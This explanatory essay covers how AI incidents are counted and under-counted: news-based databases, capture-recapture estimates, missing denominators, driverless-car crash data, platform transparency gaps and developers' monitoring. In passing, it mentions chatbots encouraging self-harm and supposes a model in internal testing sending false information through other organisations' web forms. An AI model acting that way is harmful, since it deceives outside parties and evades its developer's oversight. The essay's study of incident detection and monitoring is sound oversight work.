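The OECD monitor has about six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database, but it is not necessarily six times as complete, because it may record a second incident when a newspaper returns to a story a month later. The AI Incident Database would normally add the later article to the existing entry. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found between 1 and 58 reports per incident in that database. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) concludes that some uncertainty about the cause,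 extent and severity of incidents is unavoidable.

A single entry can also stand for thousands of cases. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm among US users, or failed to discourage it. The search found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Counting individual harms instead of entries gave 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the 2025 total probably comes from three entries that were composite accounts, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users.

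### Why the two databases cannot show how much is missing

Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate of AI incidents. Using these two databases for one would be a problem because both depend on the news. Mengesha and colleagues think their sources probably overlap substantially.

Suppose there were 1,000 incidents last year and journalists covered 200 of them. One database includes 60% of those 200, and another, compiled independently, includes 50%. The databases then have 120 and 100 incidents, with 60 in common, and the estimate is 120 × 100 / 60 = 200. This is the number of incidents that reached the news, but only a fifth of the real total. Adding more databases built from news articles would give the same answer.

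The missing 800 would also differ from the rest. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters. Someone must detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and disclose it, and then a database must pick it up and find it within scope. If each filter let through half the incidents that reached it, fewer than 2% would enter the database. A chatbot's shocking answer to an American user has a good chance of getting through, but a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country has very little, because the harm is spread thinly and individual victims may be unable to prove it.

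Matching the entries would be difficult too. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged these two databases with a third, the AIAAIC Repository, and arrived at 9,001 incidents since 2016. They linked records that shared an article or an identifier, then had a language model compare similar records dated within 45 days of each other. When unsure, the model had to keep records apart, because a wrong merger would erase an incident while a missed one would only leave a duplicate. That rule is sensible for a catalogue, but in a capture-recapture estimate each missed merger reduces the overlap and inflates the total. Shared reliance on news would push the total down, so the estimate could look reasonable by accident.

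A better second list would come from people who learn about incidents without reading the news, such as hospital staff, insurers or the developers' own engineers. Other industries have many such channels. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added detail to another 7% that other sources had also submitted.

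Companies have good reasons not to build such a list for AI. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains that a company may have to hand over a written record of harm in a lawsuit, so the companies that best understand a failure are also the most reluctant to document it. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, had hoped companies and governments would contribute data, but says they have contributed less than he wanted.

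EU and Californian law now require developers to report certain serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. A regulator could compare these confidential reports with the public databases. The two sources would not be fully independent, since press coverage might prompt a company to report. The legal definitions also cover only a small part of what the databases include.

### The missing denominator

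Knowing the total number of incidents would still not show whether AI was becoming more or less dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues point out that raw counts mix three quantities, which can be written as

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

If recorded incidents double while use triples and the share of incidents recorded stays the same, harm per use has fallen by a third. If recorded incidents double because journalists have become twice as likely to cover each incident, and use stays the same, harm per use has not changed.

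In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) argues that the denominator, the number of opportunities for harm, is unknown for nearly every use of AI. For instance, employers don't have to disclose how many hiring decisions involved AI, and there is no register of synthetic images.

It can even be unclear what to use as the denominator of an incident rate. Santoro lists three options for AI in hospitals: every output from a model, every clinical decision that AI informed, and every patient encounter in which an AI system was active. Suppose a hospital has 20 harmful outcomes in a year with 1,000,000 outputs, 40,000 decisions and 10,000 encounters. The rate is 0.02 per thousand outputs, 0.5 per thousand decisions or 2 per thousand encounters. A company that wanted to look safe could quote the first rate without misstating anything.

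### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the main exception, because miles driven are an obvious denominator and US law requires companies to report certain crashes. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the federal road safety regulator recorded 537 crashes involving injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The same crash can appear more than once if several companies report it.

Industry figures imply that the industry drove about 57 million miles in 2024. Waymo, the largest US operator, had driven a total of about 170 million miles by the end of 2025, and its share of the industry was 49% by miles or 68% by crash reports. That puts the industry's 2025 mileage at very roughly 135 to 235 million. Reported crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from about 9 per million miles to somewhere between 4 and 8.

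Crashes are also easier to check than most AI incidents, because other people record them. A driver whose car is hit may call the police or make an insurance claim, whether or not the operator reports the crash. Suppose a company reports 50 injury crashes in a city, the police have records of 40 involving its cars, and 36 are on both lists. The capture-recapture estimate of the total is about 56. The four crashes that appear only on the police list are more useful to a regulator than this total, because the regulator can ask the company to explain each one.

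The police are more likely to attend serious crashes, so a company that reports 90% of the crashes they attend may still leave out many minor ones. Insurance claims would help identify these, since even a dented door gives someone a reason to claim. But if the company insures its own fleet and handles the claims itself, the claims records also come from the company and aren't an independent check.

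### Companies' reports set against other records

Social media platforms' self-reported records can be inconsistent even when the law requires them. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, large platforms must send a record of each moderation decision, such as removing a post, to a public database. They must also publish periodic reports with totals.

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, compared the eight largest social media platforms' own reports with all 353 million decisions that the platforms submitted to the database in its first 100 days, in 2023. X, formerly Twitter, had the most inconsistencies. Its report listed about 2.05 million actions over 54 days, while the database contained 466,400 over 100 days, so the report implied roughly eight times as many actions per day. X also reported that automated systems took 74% of its actions against accounts,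 yet it marked every decision in the database as involving no automation. TikTok, by contrast, reported that 45% of its removals of content other than advertisements were automatic, compared with 95% in the database.

The European Commission then introduced common templates for the reports. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, repeated the comparison for the second half of 2025. For decisions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms of service, the totals were:

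| Platform | Database | Platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| X | none | 20.87 million |

The database had far fewer of these decisions than the reports for LinkedIn, Snapchat, YouTube and X. For decisions that followed outside notices of illegal content, the database had more for Snapchat than the company's report did, 1,755,538 compared with 2,961. That looks more like two departments using different categories than an attempt to hide anything.

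Both sets of figures come from the platforms, so Facebook's close match shows only that its figures are consistent with each other. The large gaps show that at least one figure is wrong or that the two count different things. Common templates did not prevent these gaps.

Public incident lists can also be compared with company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Allmendinger and colleagues could match 1,901 of their 9,001 incidents to the filings of companies that had provided or deployed the AI system. In half of these cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next periodic filing. Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The company reported the incident itself in just 33 cases (1.7%).

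This is weak evidence of concealment, because companies have to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important, and one wrong answer from a chatbot seldom matters to a company as large as Alphabet. The study also leaves out companies that do not file with the SEC, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. But the low rate fits what Richards and colleagues found in the AI Incident Database. Its editors began recording public responses from developers and deployers in 2023, and only 5.8% of new incidents since then had one.

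These percentages are not enough to estimate the total number of incidents. The SEC study began with incidents in public databases and looked for them in filings. A capture-recapture estimate would also need the number of incidents in filings that the databases missed.

### Developers' own disclosures

Some incidents would be hard for outsiders to learn about unless the developer disclosed them. For example, a developer might report that during an internal test, one of its models sent false information to ten other organisations through forms on their websites.

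Organisations like these could serve as a second source, because their websites receive such forms whether or not the developer notices. But they may discard the forms as spam without knowing that an AI model sent them. If the developer published the network addresses that its models had used, website owners could search their logs for anything sent from those addresses. If they found 20 false forms, and the developer had reported only ten of them, its monitoring would have caught about half. If the developer contacted only the ten organisations it already knew about, they would find only the forms it had already reported, and its list would look complete.

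A developer could also check how many user-reported harms its own monitoring had detected. McGregor notes that many companies already collect complaints and bug reports without labelling them as incidents. However, users may never learn of harm to other people.

An outside reviewer can also examine how well a developer looks for problems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, did so in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have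 detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### What a report of zero incidents shows

A developer that reports no incidents may have had none, or may have failed to notice them. If it detects each incident with probability p, and each detection is independent, the chance that it misses all of n incidents is

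(1 − p)ⁿ

The table gives the smallest number of incidents for which that chance is below 5%.

| Probability of detecting an incident | A report of zero is evidence against |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2 or more incidents |
| 50% | 5 or more |
| 10% | 29 or more |
| 1% | 299 or more |

If nobody knows the probability of detection, a report of zero sets no upper limit on the number of incidents. Even a high average detection rate can mislead, because incidents of the same kind may go undetected for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a developer's monitoring cannot detect a certain kind of incident at all. Then a report of zero incidents of that kind is at most ten times as likely if there were none as if there were thousands.

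Ranking developers by their reported incidents would also reward poor monitoring. A developer that has 50 incidents and detects 80% of them will report 40. One that has 200 and detects 10% will report 20, so it will seem twice as safe.

Developers could measure the probability that an incident is detected by staging some without telling the staff who monitor the models. This is capture-recapture with one complete list, since the people staging the incidents know about all of them. If the staff notice 12 out of 20, the estimated probability is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 36% to 81%. Even if the true probability were 36%, a later report of zero incidents would be evidence against there having been seven or more of the kind staged. Real incidents may be harder to notice, particularly if the people who design the staged ones also built the monitoring system.
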